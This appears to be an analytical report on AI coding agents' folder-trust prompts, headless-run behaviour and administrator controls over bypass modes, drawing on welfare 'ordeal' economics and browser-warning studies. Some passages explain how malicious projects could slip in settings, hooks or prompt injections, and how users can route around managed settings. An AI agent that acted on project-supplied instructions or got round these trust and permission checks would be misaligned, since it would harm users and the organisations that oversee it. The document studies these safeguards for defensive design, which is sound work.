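The VS Code team first had the editor open new folders in Restricted Mode, show a small security icon, and ask about trust only when a feature needed it. In testing, people ignored the notification, and usage data showed that few granted trust through it. Participants in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. The team then switched to a dialog that appeared as soon as the user opened a folder and blocked the window until they answered.

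Microsoft has since partly reversed course. According to its current guide, *Workspace Trust*, the startup dialog is off by default, and new folders open in Restricted Mode with a banner at the top. The trust prompt also appears if the user tries to open a terminal or run a task. Restricted Mode now also disables AI agents, so anyone who opened the folder to use Copilot will soon notice the restriction. That might make a quiet prompt harder to miss than it was in 2021, but Microsoft gives no usage figures for the new default.

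### What trust unlocks

In Claude Code, a project's allow rules (which approve actions in advance), its requests for access to extra folders, and most of its environment variables take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Rules that block an action or require a prompt apply immediately, because Anthropic reasons that they can only restrict the agent.

Codex ignores an untrusted project's settings, hooks and command rules but still loads the user's own. Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, treats a project's settings, skills and agent files in much the same way. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe asks about trust only if it finds something that requires it. This avoids unnecessary prompts, although a single AGENTS.md file, which holds instructions for agents, is enough to trigger the question.

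In Copilot's command-line version, trust is more about file access. GitHub describes trusted folders as those where Copilot can read, change and run files.

Trust can also determine which approval modes are available. The clearest example is Gemini CLI, which prompts before every tool call in an untrusted folder, even if the user has turned on auto-approve for all their projects. However, Google leaves the trust feature off by default, so this protection applies only to people who enable it in the settings.

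Codex also asks for approval more often in untrusted projects. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that since version 0.149, released in August, Codex has required approval for every command in such a project unless an explicit rule allows it. OpenAI removed the list of known-safe commands that had been exempt. Depending on the setup, Codex may also run in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

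In Anthropic's and Mistral's tools, folder trust covers what the project supplies, and the user chooses the approval mode separately. Neither company describes an approval mode that depends on trust.

| Tool | What waits for trust | Where the answer goes | Subfolders | Headless run without a saved answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and extensions | A list of trusted folders in the editor | Covered | None described |
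| Claude Code | Project allow rules, extra folders, most environment variables | `~/.claude.json` | Covered, except separate repositories inside the folder | Skips allow rules; some other project content can still load |
| Codex | Project settings, hooks and command rules | `config.toml` in the user's Codex folder | Settings load from the project's top folder down to the working folder | Ignores project settings |
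| Gemini CLI, with trust turned on | Project settings, environment files, MCP servers, custom commands, auto-approve | `~/.gemini/trustedFolders.json` | Covered if the user trusts the parent folder | Exits with an error |
| Copilot command line | Reading, changing and running files | `~/.copilot/config.json`, unless the user trusts one session only | Covered | None described |
| Vibe | Project settings, skills and agent files | `~/.vibe/trusted_folders.toml` | The user can trust the full repository | Never asks; `--trust` grants trust for one run |

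The command-line tools all save the answer to the trust prompt in the user's home folder, not in the project, so a project can't come with its acceptance already recorded.

### Settings a project can't supply

Project files cannot turn on bypass mode or auto mode in Claude Code, even after the user trusts the project. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn on bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. Claude Code also ignores custom rules for auto mode's classifier in a project's shared settings. Otherwise, a project could make the classifier allow more for a user already in auto mode.

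Projects can still make some settings stricter. For example, a project can stop Claude Code's file tools from reading outside the working folders, and the user's own settings can't undo that.

Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project. It normally applies these rules without waiting for the user to trust the folder, because they belong to the user. A project's author could exploit that by including a file with the same name in the download. If the file is part of the project's tracked history, Claude Code therefore treats its rules as the project's and doesn't apply them until the user trusts the folder.

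Codex limits project settings differently. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the settings that a project can never supply, including those that redirect the user's credentials or run notification commands on their machine. The list doesn't include the approval policy or the sandbox mode, and OpenAI's *Config basics* ranks a trusted project's settings above the user's own. A trusted project can therefore apparently turn off both approval prompts and the sandbox, unless an organisation forbids it. If so, trusting a folder in Codex could amount to opting in to bypass mode, a much bigger decision than trusting one in Claude Code.

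The tools also differ in how much a user approves by trusting a folder. Claude Code adds an approval prompt for MCP servers that a project defines, so the user can decide about them separately from the rest of the folder. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that VS Code can start such servers without another prompt once the user trusts the project.

### Headless runs

A script can't answer a trust prompt, so the vendor has to decide what the tool does when no answer is saved. Stopping is the safest choice, and assuming trust is the most convenient.

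IBM's *Folder terpercaya*, a guide to trusted folders in its command-line agent Bob Shell, explains that a non-interactive run treats a folder as trusted if the user has never made a decision about it. If the user has marked the folder untrusted, Bob Shell overrides `--yolo` and allows only tools that don't need approval. The protection therefore depends on someone having already considered the folder, which is least likely with a new download.

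In a headless run, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning, but it can still load other content from the project, apparently including ordinary hooks. Anthropic tells users to decide what an unfamiliar project may run before they start. For example, they can launch with `--bare` to ignore the project's hooks, skills and MCP servers, although its environment variables and some helper commands still apply. Background sessions are stricter. In an untrusted folder, Claude Code shows the trust dialog first if a user starts the session from a terminal, and exits with an error if a script tries to start it.

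Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in headless runs. An April 2026 security advisory warned that this could let a malicious project run code on the machine. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates the vulnerability 10.0 out of 10 for severity. The fix requires explicit trust before Gemini CLI processes a project's configuration files. According to the advisory text published by Mondoo, a security company, the change would break some automated pipelines. Pipelines that relied on automatic trust would not load the project's settings until someone updated the pipelines.

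Google's trust guide is hard to reconcile with this fix. It describes an error for headless runs in untrusted folders, but only when the trust feature is on, and the feature is off by default. Anyone relying on the check in a pipeline may want to test it with an untrusted folder.

A pipeline's owner can set `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE=true`, which makes Gemini CLI trust whatever folder the job runs in. That is reasonable if the job only handles the company's own code. If it reviews contributions from strangers, the setting removes the protection of the folder trust check, because the owner has approved those projects before anyone has seen them.

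### Asking before the user has looked

An early question makes users judge a folder they may not have opened yet, but vendors have some good reasons for asking then. A tool may act on a project's configuration as soon as it loads, so a later question could come too late. VS Code's 2021 experiment also showed that people may overlook a postponed question or mistake the restrictions for a fault.

Another reason Dias gives is that VS Code can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user usually knows whether they wrote it, got it from their employer or found it online. They can use that knowledge without reading any of the project's code.

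A project's origin is useful evidence of whether an agent can work there safely, but it isn't conclusive. Honest authors may include files written by other people, and Microsoft warns that an agent could read any file in the project and encounter a prompt injection. The project can also change after the user has trusted it. Mistral advises reviewing a project's Vibe configuration whenever it changes, but Vibe doesn't show the trust prompt again for a folder the user has already trusted. A user who trusted a folder in March could therefore receive a new hook in a June update without another prompt.

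Some dialogs help by listing what the folder contains. Claude Code lists the allow rules and extra folders that the project would add. Gemini CLI scans for commands, hooks, MCP servers and changed settings, and flags dangerous ones, such as a setting that turns off the sandbox. Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, so it's a pity that Google leaves the feature off. Vibe lists the files it found but doesn't analyse them, so the user still has to open them to learn what they do.

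VS Code's Restricted Mode addresses the problem more directly by letting users read the whole project in the editor before deciding whether to trust it, but they can't ask an agent to help them inspect it.

### When saying no costs too much

Refusing trust is only a real choice if the user can still get some work done. In VS Code, a user who wants an agent to fix a stranger's code has to trust the folder first. Gemini CLI still works in an untrusted folder, but it prompts before every tool call and doesn't load custom commands, including ones the user wrote for all their projects.

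Codex once had an even harsher restriction by mistake, as choosing "Don't trust" made it block every file write instead of requesting approval. OpenAI's *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding*, a code change, fixed this by saving the refusal and making Codex ask before it makes changes. Users who refuse trust can now work with the agent, though the August change means they face more prompts.

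Vibe has the mildest penalty for refusing, since it only leaves out the project's configuration. However, it prompts again the next time the user starts it in that folder, so a user who doesn't trust the folder has to keep refusing, while accepting once ends the prompts.

### One question per project

A developer who tries many projects will see the trust prompt often and may start to pay less attention to it. VS Code and Gemini CLI let users avoid repeated prompts by trusting a parent folder, which covers every project inside it. Dias keeps Microsoft's code in one trusted folder and everything else in a separate `scratch` folder that stays untrusted by default. Microsoft now suggests a similar arrangement, with one parent folder for trusted projects and another for projects under evaluation.

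Trusting a parent folder in VS Code works well for people who are careful about where they put things. If a user trusts the folder that holds all their code and later downloads a stranger's project into it, VS Code opens the project as trusted without a prompt. In Claude Code, trust in a parent folder doesn't extend to a separate repository inside it, so a newly downloaded repository triggers its own prompt in an interactive session. People who do trust everything in the folder therefore see more prompts.

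VS Code users can also avoid the question altogether by turning Workspace Trust off, either permanently with a setting or for one session with a launch flag. Microsoft advises against the permanent setting, but someone tired of the banner can use it without understanding what Restricted Mode was protecting them from.

### What a "yes" measures

As with warning dialogs, the saved answer doesn't show why the user said yes. They may know where the folder came from and have checked its configuration, or they may only want to start work.

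Suppose a developer opens 50 new folders in a year, 48 containing their employer's code and two containing strangers' projects. If they accept every prompt without reading it, they will probably be right at least 48 times. If they instead check the two strangers' projects carefully, find nothing wrong and trust those as well, the record will show the same 50 acceptances.

VS Code's early testing gives some reason to doubt that acceptance rates measure knowledge. Few people granted trust when the notification was easy to ignore, but the user studies suggest that many had missed it rather than judged the folder unsafe. A low acceptance rate can therefore reflect a badly placed prompt. Similarly, a high rate may mostly reflect a dialog that blocks users' work until they answer.

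A vendor could learn more by comparing answers across folders. If users refuse strangers' projects much more often than their own, their answers probably reflect some knowledge of where the code came from. Google could run a sharper test with Gemini CLI by checking whether people refuse more often when the dialog warns that a setting turns off the sandbox. If the warning makes no difference, they are probably accepting just so they can start working.

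## Product documentation: administrator controls

A determined user can get past a warning dialog, a root check or a folder trust prompt alone. With administrator controls, someone else in the organisation, usually in IT or security, chooses a setting that applies to everyone's copy of the tool and overrides users' own settings.

### How a managed setting reaches a laptop

Suppose a company wants to forbid bypass mode in Claude Code. Its administrator sets `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"` in the company's managed settings. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes three main ways to deliver them:

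- Anthropic's server stores the settings, and Claude Code downloads them when an employee signs in with a company account.
- The company's device management software, which configures laptops remotely, writes them to the part of the operating system that holds policies.
- The administrator puts a file called `managed-settings.json` in a system folder on each machine.

In Claude Code, managed settings override launch options, project settings and the user's own settings, so an employee can't undo an administrator's ban on auto-approve by typing a flag or editing a personal settings file.

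The ranking only helps if the employee can't change the managed settings. System folders and operating system policies normally require administrator rights to edit. Server delivery is weaker, and Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop the company doesn't manage, an employee can bypass it without administrator rights. Claude Code also skips the download if the employee has set it to use another cloud provider, which some people do for ordinary reasons.

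Server delivery can also fail by accident. When an employee signs in on a new machine, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings, then opens the session while the download continues. If the download fails and there is no saved copy, the session shows a warning and runs without the company's server settings. Administrators can make Claude Code exit instead, but then nobody can start work while Anthropic's server is unreachable. An automated job that signs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console doesn't receive the company's settings either, because it belongs to a separate organisation. Headless runs also don't show the bypass warning, so such a job could miss both hurdles.

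Claude Code defaults to the safer option for most mistakes in the settings file. If the value for the bypass ban is garbled, it enforces the ban, and if the whole file is malformed, it won't start. However, an administrator who makes the file readable only by root to protect it can accidentally disable the policy, because Claude Code starts without the file if it can't read it.

### Claude Code's two switches

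Anthropic gives administrators separate switches for bypass mode and auto mode. If an administrator forbids auto mode, it disappears from the Shift+Tab cycle, sessions launched in it start in Manual mode instead, and running sessions leave it when the new setting arrives. A company can therefore forbid bypass mode but keep auto mode, which still lets staff avoid most prompts. A stricter company can forbid both and also ignore employees' own saved approval rules.

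Organisations with the US health-privacy (HIPAA) configuration start in Manual mode, but auto mode and bypass mode both remain available. The terminal shows a note that auto mode isn't the organisation's default, along with the shortcut for switching to it. Unless an administrator forbids auto mode, a hospital's programmers can reach it by pressing that shortcut a few times.

Administrators can also remove friction by making bypass mode the managed default and recording acceptance of its warning for everyone. An employee could then start in bypass mode without choosing it or reading the warning.

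### VS Code and Copilot

VS Code has two forms of auto-approve, which administrators control through separate settings. Setting the `ChatToolsAutoApprove` policy to false stops developers from turning on the form that applies to every workspace. While the policy applies, VS Code offers only one-time approvals and ignores approvals that developers saved earlier. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, a different managed setting controls Allow all, the bypass level for a single session. An administrator who sets only the first apparently leaves Allow all available. Microsoft advises administrators to try a harmless action that the policy should block, because some agents on a machine may not enforce a setting that has reached it.

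When an organisation blocks Allow all, the option stays in the menu but turns grey, with a briefcase icon and the label "Disabled by policy". Employees can see that the company made the decision, and they know whom to ask about it. In Claude Code, by contrast, auto mode disappears from the shortcut when it is blocked, which a developer could mistake for a fault. The disadvantage of Microsoft's approach is that it reminds staff every day of an option they can't use.

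In June 2026, GitHub extended the bypass ban to Copilot's command-line version as well as VS Code. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* explains that an administrator adds the ban to a settings file in one of the company's private repositories. Copilot applies it to everyone whose licence comes through the company's enterprise account, so it presumably doesn't cover an employee who uses Copilot through a personal subscription.

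### Gemini CLI, Cursor and Windows

Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a strict mode that stops Gemini CLI users from entering `yolo` mode. It is on by default for enterprise users, who can't turn it off on their own machines. But when an administrator requires everyone to have an MCP server, Gemini CLI by default runs that server's tools without the user's approval, so the administrator has opted everyone in.

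Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users choose between model review, a list of approved commands, and a mode called Run Everything. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* explains that Enterprise customers can set policies for these modes. The cheaper Teams plan doesn't include that control. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, William_MacDonald asked on Cursor's forum how to stop agents from running any code for a whole team. A reply said that each developer could choose "Ask Every Time", but only Enterprise administrators could enforce it. A company on the Teams plan therefore has to rely on every developer to choose that setting and keep it.

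According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated in December 2025, Windows' agent features were off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn them on. This turned them on for every account on the machine, including those of people who never asked for them. The features were in preview then, so Microsoft may have changed this since.

Brink (2026), in *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, describes a newer Windows setting that lets Microsoft's Cowork agent perform some tasks automatically. The setting can apply to one account or to all users, which suggests that people can turn it on for themselves.

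### Permitted by default or forbidden by default

Administrator controls either leave a mode available until an administrator forbids it or block it for everyone until an administrator permits it.

Only the second design, in which a mode is forbidden by default, adds a hurdle to opting in, because somebody has to decide to allow the mode before the first employee can use it. If a mode is permitted by default and the administrator does nothing, the employee faces the same steps as someone working alone. If the administrator forbids it, the employee cannot opt in without negotiating an exception.

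| Mode or feature | If the administrator does nothing | What the administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Permitted | Forbid it |
| Claude Code, auto mode in the terminal | Permitted, and usually the starting mode | Forbid it |
| VS Code, Assisted and Allow all | Permitted | Forbid either one |
| Copilot command line, automatic approval | Permitted | Forbid it |
| Cursor, Run Everything | Permitted | Forbid it, on the Enterprise plan |
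| Gemini CLI, `yolo` mode for enterprise users | Forbidden | Permit it |
| VS Code, Claude and Codex agents under managed Copilot settings | Forbidden | Permit either one |
| Windows agent features, as of December 2025 | Off | Turn them on for the whole machine |

The difference probably matters most in organisations where nobody has thought about agents yet. Their staff can use bypass mode in Claude Code but not in the enterprise version of Gemini CLI, and in both cases this reflects the vendor's choice more than the organisation's.

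Anthropic used both designs when it launched auto mode. In the terminal, the feature was available unless an administrator disabled it. In the desktop app, it was off until an administrator turned it on, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent can propose code changes that trigger a project's automated jobs, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, a person must approve those jobs before they run. Repository administrators have been able to remove that requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub acknowledges the risk but says the approval step slows down testing.

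VS Code disables the Claude and Codex agents whenever a company has any managed Copilot settings, because neither agent can enforce them. Even a setting that only concerns usage data can have this effect. An administrator can permit the agents by name, but they then run without Copilot's managed permission and sandbox controls. A company that has forbidden Allow all could therefore reopen a similar gap without realizing it by approving a request to use Claude or Codex.

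### Who makes the decision

The main argument for administrator controls is that administrators have more reason than developers to think beforehand about the damage an agent could do. A developer who turns on bypass mode gets all the convenience, but if the agent deletes a shared database or leaks customers' data, the employer suffers much of the harm and the administrator has to answer for it.

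Administrators may also be too cautious. An administrator who forbids bypass mode doesn't have to deal with the extra prompts, and nobody is likely to blame them for slightly slower work. Someone affected by both the drawbacks and the benefits of a ban might permit the mode in a well-isolated container, but an administrator finds it simpler to forbid it everywhere.

The control doesn't test what individual users know. If 40 developers at a company want bypass mode and 20 of them understand the risks, the administrator either blocks all 40 or lets them all continue to the warning dialog. Any selection is between organisations, and that may be poor too, because an administrator might permit a mode after careful thought or because a few developers kept asking.

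Administrators could use finer controls to select individuals. GitHub supports different settings for different teams, and Anthropic suggests deploying a separate file to each group that needs its own policy. A company could permit bypass mode only for developers who work in containers and can explain what the agent can reach. The vendors provide the controls for this but don't describe any check of users' understanding, so the company would have to design one.

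Administrator controls mostly don't constrain people who administer their own machines. A freelancer or student has no administrator to ask, and the owner of a home PC is usually its administrator, so meeting the Windows requirement only takes finding a switch. An employee with administrator rights on a company laptop can also edit the managed settings file, though device management software can restore it on a schedule.

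### Bans and unmanaged tools

A ban might also push staff towards tools that the company doesn't manage. Anthropic's managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover a developer who uses the same model through another program. In the code editor Zed, staff may not even have to leave the application. According to Zed's *Admin Controls*, the organisation's controls don't cover models that users reach with their own keys, models running on their own machines, or external agents.

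Users who are blocked from auto-run have a reason to look for other tools. In *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist*, a Cursor user at a large company complained that programming tasks kept stalling while the agent waited for approval. The user asked Cursor to let administrators approve a list of commands and allow deletions inside the project. The complaint shows that a ban can disrupt work, but it isn't evidence that people leave, since this user was still working in the managed tool and wanted a better policy.

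The best reply to the objection is that most developers probably won't go to the trouble of switching to an unmanaged tool. Suppose a ban stops 40 developers from using bypass mode and five of them switch, so that five people are running agents without checks instead of 40. Those five may be more dangerous than before, because the company can't see what their agents do or require a sandbox. But the ban increases the total risk only if they become, on average, more than eight times as risky. If 20 had switched, a doubling of their risk would cancel the benefit.

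Developers have the strongest reason to look for another tool when their company forbids every form of auto-approve. A company can reduce the number who switch by permitting something nearly as convenient. An obvious compromise is to forbid bypass mode but allow auto mode. Another is OpenAI's approach with its own staff, who can't choose Full access but get a sandbox with common commands approved in advance.

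The vendors' documentation doesn't report how many organisations use any of these controls or how many employees change tools after a ban, so it doesn't show whether 5 or 20 is the more realistic number. Without those figures, low use of bypass mode at large companies is also harder to interpret, because staff may not want it or may not be allowed to use it.

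## Theory: whom a hurdle screens out

The vendors' manuals list the steps for turning on auto-approve, but not which users give up along the way. Economists have studied a similar problem in welfare programmes, where a government wants to help poor people but can't easily tell who is poor. The government can make everyone queue, travel or fill in forms, in the hope that only people who really need the money will bother.

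### Ordeals

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, called this kind of requirement an ordeal, meaning a pure burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. In their example, a payment would give one person 100 units of well-being and another only 10. If claiming it takes away 11 units, the first person still gains 89, while the second would lose 1 and so doesn't claim. The government doesn't need to find out which person would gain more from the payment.

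Both people in this example face the same burden, and it sorts them because they value the payment differently. An ordeal works better if it is also less of a burden for the people the government wants to reach. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of public health insurance that pays only for treatment in hospital. Most seriously ill people want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule burdens them little. It can still be a burden for some of them, as it was for a girl with a brain infection who preferred to be treated at home. President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

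The main objection to ordeals is that the people who most need a benefit may be the least able to get past the hurdle. Behavioural economists use the word "sludge" for friction that keeps people from things that would make them better off. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) explains one version of this objection, in which poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax" that leaves people with less attention for tasks such as benefit applications.

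Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that a small change to ordeal theory can produce this result. In their model, an ordeal improves targeting if it burdens the people the programme is meant to exclude more than those it is meant to help, and worsens it if the reverse is true. A queue is a greater burden on well-paid people because their time is worth more, but a complicated form may be easier for them.

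Even a well-designed hurdle sorts some people wrongly. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, treat complexity as a by-product of screening. Stricter checks may identify eligible people more accurately, but they also put some of them off. In their model, even the best possible programme rejects some people who qualify, leaves others who qualify unenrolled, and pays some who don't qualify.

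A vendor can probably accept turning away more of the right people than a welfare office can, because an informed user who gives up on bypass mode still has approval prompts or model-reviewed mode. That user loses much less than someone who misses out on a disability pension.

The people who benefit most from auto-approve aren't necessarily the ones vendors want to let use it. Ordeals suit welfare programmes because those who gain most from a payment tend to be the people the government wants to help. Auto-approve saves the most time for heavy users of agents, who may or may not understand the risk.

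### A simple model of opting in

Suppose a user turns on auto-approve when

n(b − r) > F

Here n is the number of sessions they expect to run, b is the time auto-approve saves per session, r is the loss they expect per session from things going wrong, and F is the one-time effort of getting past the hurdle. The last three are in minutes.

If auto-approve saves five minutes per session and the user expects no losses from it, the first session more than makes up for the time spent on a one-minute warning dialog. A container that takes three hours to set up needs 36 sessions to save that much time. A developer who runs one session every working day would get there in just over seven weeks, while someone who runs one a month would need three years. A long setup therefore favours heavy users, but the effort of a single click deters almost nobody.

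When a hurdle recurs every session, the number of sessions doesn't affect whether a user opts in. If typing a launch flag takes f minutes each time, the user opts in when b − r > f. Heavy users have no advantage until they save the flag in a script, which turns it into a one-time hurdle.

The time saved also depends on what the user would do otherwise. Someone who already uses model-reviewed mode has few prompts to remove, so bypass mode might save them only half a minute per session. The three-hour container would then break even at 360 sessions instead of 36. A vendor can therefore reduce demand for bypass mode by improving the alternative, without making bypass mode harder to reach. In a loose parallel, Kleven and Kopczuk found in the 2008 version of their paper that benefit levels generally screen people better than complexity or eligibility rules.

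### Informing users and imposing costs

A warning takes time to dismiss, which adds to F, but it can also change r by informing users about the risk. Suppose a user thinks they would lose a 40-hour working week, or 2,400 minutes, to a serious accident. The table shows how their decision depends on how likely they think an accident is. The last column counts only the container's setup time, not the protection it gives.

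| Expected chance of an accident per session | r, in minutes | Sessions to break even: one-minute dialog | Sessions to break even: three-hour container |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 69 |
| 1 in 600 | 4 | 1 | 180 |
| 1 in 500 | 4.8 | 5 | 900 |
| 1 in 400 | 6 | Never | Never |

If the user thinks the chance is above 1 in 480, the expected loss is larger than the time saved, and they won't opt in even if the hurdle takes no time or effort. A one-minute warning that raises their estimate from zero to 1 in 400 is enough to stop them. If they expect to run 200 sessions, a vendor would need a hurdle that took almost 17 hours to stop them through effort alone.

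Better information can also lead more people to use auto-approve. Someone who has avoided it might learn that a sandbox blocks the accidents they worried about, and reasonably decide to turn auto-approve on. So the number of people who decline after seeing a warning is a poor measure of how well the warning informs users.

Effort alone can even select the wrong people. Suppose two users each expect to run 40 sessions. One has never thought about the risk, so their r is zero, while the other expects to lose one minute per session to it. If the hurdle takes three hours, the first user expects to save 200 minutes for 180 minutes of work and goes ahead. The second expects to save only 160 and gives up. All else equal, the more someone worries about the risk, the less reason they have to complete the hurdle.

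Knowledge can offset this if it makes the hurdle quicker to pass. A user who has built containers before might need 30 minutes instead of three hours. If they expect to lose six minutes per session on their own laptop but only one in a container, they would never use bypass mode on the laptop, but building the container would be worthwhile for eight or more sessions. So a hurdle selects informed users only if their knowledge makes it easier to pass or if the hurdle changes what people expect to lose.

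The model leaves out the irritation of prompts and people's tendency to overreact to small hassles. Because of that tendency, a restart might deter more users than one would expect from a delay of a few seconds. The user's r also excludes damage to anyone else, such as an employer.

### What the model predicts for each hurdle

A warning dialog takes so little effort to accept that it can screen people out only by informing them, and only if they read it. A launch flag takes longer to find the first time, so it slightly favors people who read manuals or forums.

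Environment refusals can take real effort to get past, but the skills that make this easier may have little to do with agents. Someone used to Linux can switch from root to an ordinary account in about a minute, while a beginner might need an afternoon, so the root check mostly selects people who know Linux.

Users answer a folder trust prompt for each project, so n is only the number of sessions they expect to run in that project. A smaller n makes little difference when the answer takes five seconds. Information about where the folder came from or what its settings would do could change their decision. But refusing may mean they can't use the agent there at all, so saying yes gains them much more than a few skipped prompts, and the warning has to be quite alarming to outweigh that.

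With administrator controls, F is the effort of persuading someone to allow the mode. The employees who push hardest will tend to be heavy users who aren't worried about the risk. An administrator could counter this by checking what each applicant understands, since an informed employee could answer in five minutes, while others would have to learn first. Administrator controls are probably the easiest of the four families of hurdle to lower for people who understand the risk.

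### Welfare programmes as a test

Field studies of welfare programmes show that hurdles can change who gets through, but not always in the direction the designer wants.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested an application requirement for a programme that paid poor Indonesian families about $130 a year for six years. In half of the 400 villages studied, officials drew up a list of households, visited them and automatically enrolled those who passed a test based on their assets. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site to take the test. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and travel.

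Poorer households were much more likely to apply. About 61% of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 10% at the 95th. People who applied and received benefits consumed 21% less than beneficiaries in the automatic enrolment villages. That gap fell to 11% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared villages within the same small areas, but it was 18 to 19% in a larger sample of beneficiaries.

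The requirement still kept out some of the people the programme was for, since about 40% of the very poorest households didn't apply. But 16% of the poorest households received benefits where people had to apply, compared with 7% under automatic enrolment. Automatic enrolment may have reached fewer because officials left many of these households off their lists.

Alatas and colleagues tested a higher hurdle by randomly placing some registration sites about 1.9 kilometres away on average and others 0.3 kilometres away. The longer trip reduced applications but had no detectable effect on the mix of rich and poor applicants. The researchers' explanation is that richer households expected to fail the asset test, so even a small hurdle kept them from applying.

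This explanation suggests that acknowledgement dialogs screen users poorly. The small hurdle in Indonesia worked because a real test followed it. Anyone who clicks "accept" on a bypass warning gets the mode, so a user who doesn't understand the risk has no reason to expect to be turned away.

Deshpande and Li found a hurdle that disproportionately screened out people who would have qualified for disability benefits. They studied the closure of 118 local US Social Security offices, which help people apply for the benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%.

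Applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions, but by only about 5% among healthier people whom the programme would have rejected and 3% among the most severely disabled. They fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. The longer drive explained only 4% of the overall decline. Crowding at neighbouring offices explained 54%, and other burdens of switching offices explained the rest.

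Finkelstein and Notowidigdo lowered the hurdles instead. They studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania, aged 60 or over, who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were sent nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter saying that they probably qualified and 18% of those sent a similar letter that also offered help applying by phone.

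The extra enrollees were less needy. Average monthly benefits, which are lower for people with more income, were $146 among enrollees who got no letter, $115 in the letter-only group and $101 in the group offered help. This suggests that the original hurdles had screened out less needy people more often than needier ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. However, about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Some of them may not have read the letter.

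This experiment also comes closest to separating the effect of information from the effect of effort. The letter mainly changed what people believed they could get, while the phone help made applying easier, and each increased enrolment. A vendor could run a similar test by showing some users a specific warning and making others wait equally long at a screen with no information. If the warning stopped more people, the difference would be due to its content rather than the delay.

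### Why the results may not carry over to software

These studies are good evidence that small hurdles can affect uptake and selection, but much weaker evidence about which users would stop at a particular software hurdle. An elderly person applying for food assistance and a developer trying to finish a bug fix differ in the help they need, the time they have and what they lose by giving up.

Software users can also help each other get past a hurdle. One developer can publish a script or settings file that lets everyone else do the work in a few seconds, even if they don't understand what it does. Welfare applicants find loopholes too. Some Indonesian villages required both spouses to attend, but more than a quarter of applicants brought a letter excusing one of them, and the rule didn't significantly reduce applications. However, each family needed its own letter, while thousands of people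 can copy the same settings file.

The welfare researchers could also use consumption, income or medical condition as a reasonable measure of whom the programmes were meant to reach, and compare applicants with people who did not apply. To test selection in agent tools, a vendor would need to know what users, including those who turned back, understood before they reached the hurdle.

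## Experiments on security warnings and agent permissions

In the opt-in model, a warning dialog can stop only users who read it and learn something that puts them off. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from web browsers, which also show warnings that people can click through.

### How many people click through

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. Malware warnings appear before a site that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings before one that imitates a real site to steal passwords. Both kinds of warning are nearly always correct. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site, and many are false alarms caused by badly configured sites.

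| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So people don't ignore every warning. For five of the six, they turned back most of the time.

This study was observational, and the gap between the two browsers has several possible causes. Chrome didn't let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so the data left out cases where people might have been careful. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times despite the warning would click through one warning out of two in Firefox but nine out of ten in Chrome.

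Agent tools have the same measurement problem. Claude Code and Codex differ in when they save a user's acceptance, so identical users could produce quite different acceptance rates in the two tools.

Few people seem to read certificate warnings closely. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, enough time to read a headline but not a paragraph. People who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the link to a fuller explanation on only 1.6% of the warnings.

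Some users noticed what the warning was about. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Chrome described the error in the warning's main text, while Firefox described it in a later dialog, where the type of error made little difference to whether users continued.

### What an extra click does

Chrome's malware and phishing warnings stopped fewer people than Firefox's, even though they took two clicks to pass instead of one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change it.

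In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven certificate warnings and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's standard warnings and 56.1% of warnings copied from Firefox. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal to the standard warning changed the click-through rate by less than two percentage points.

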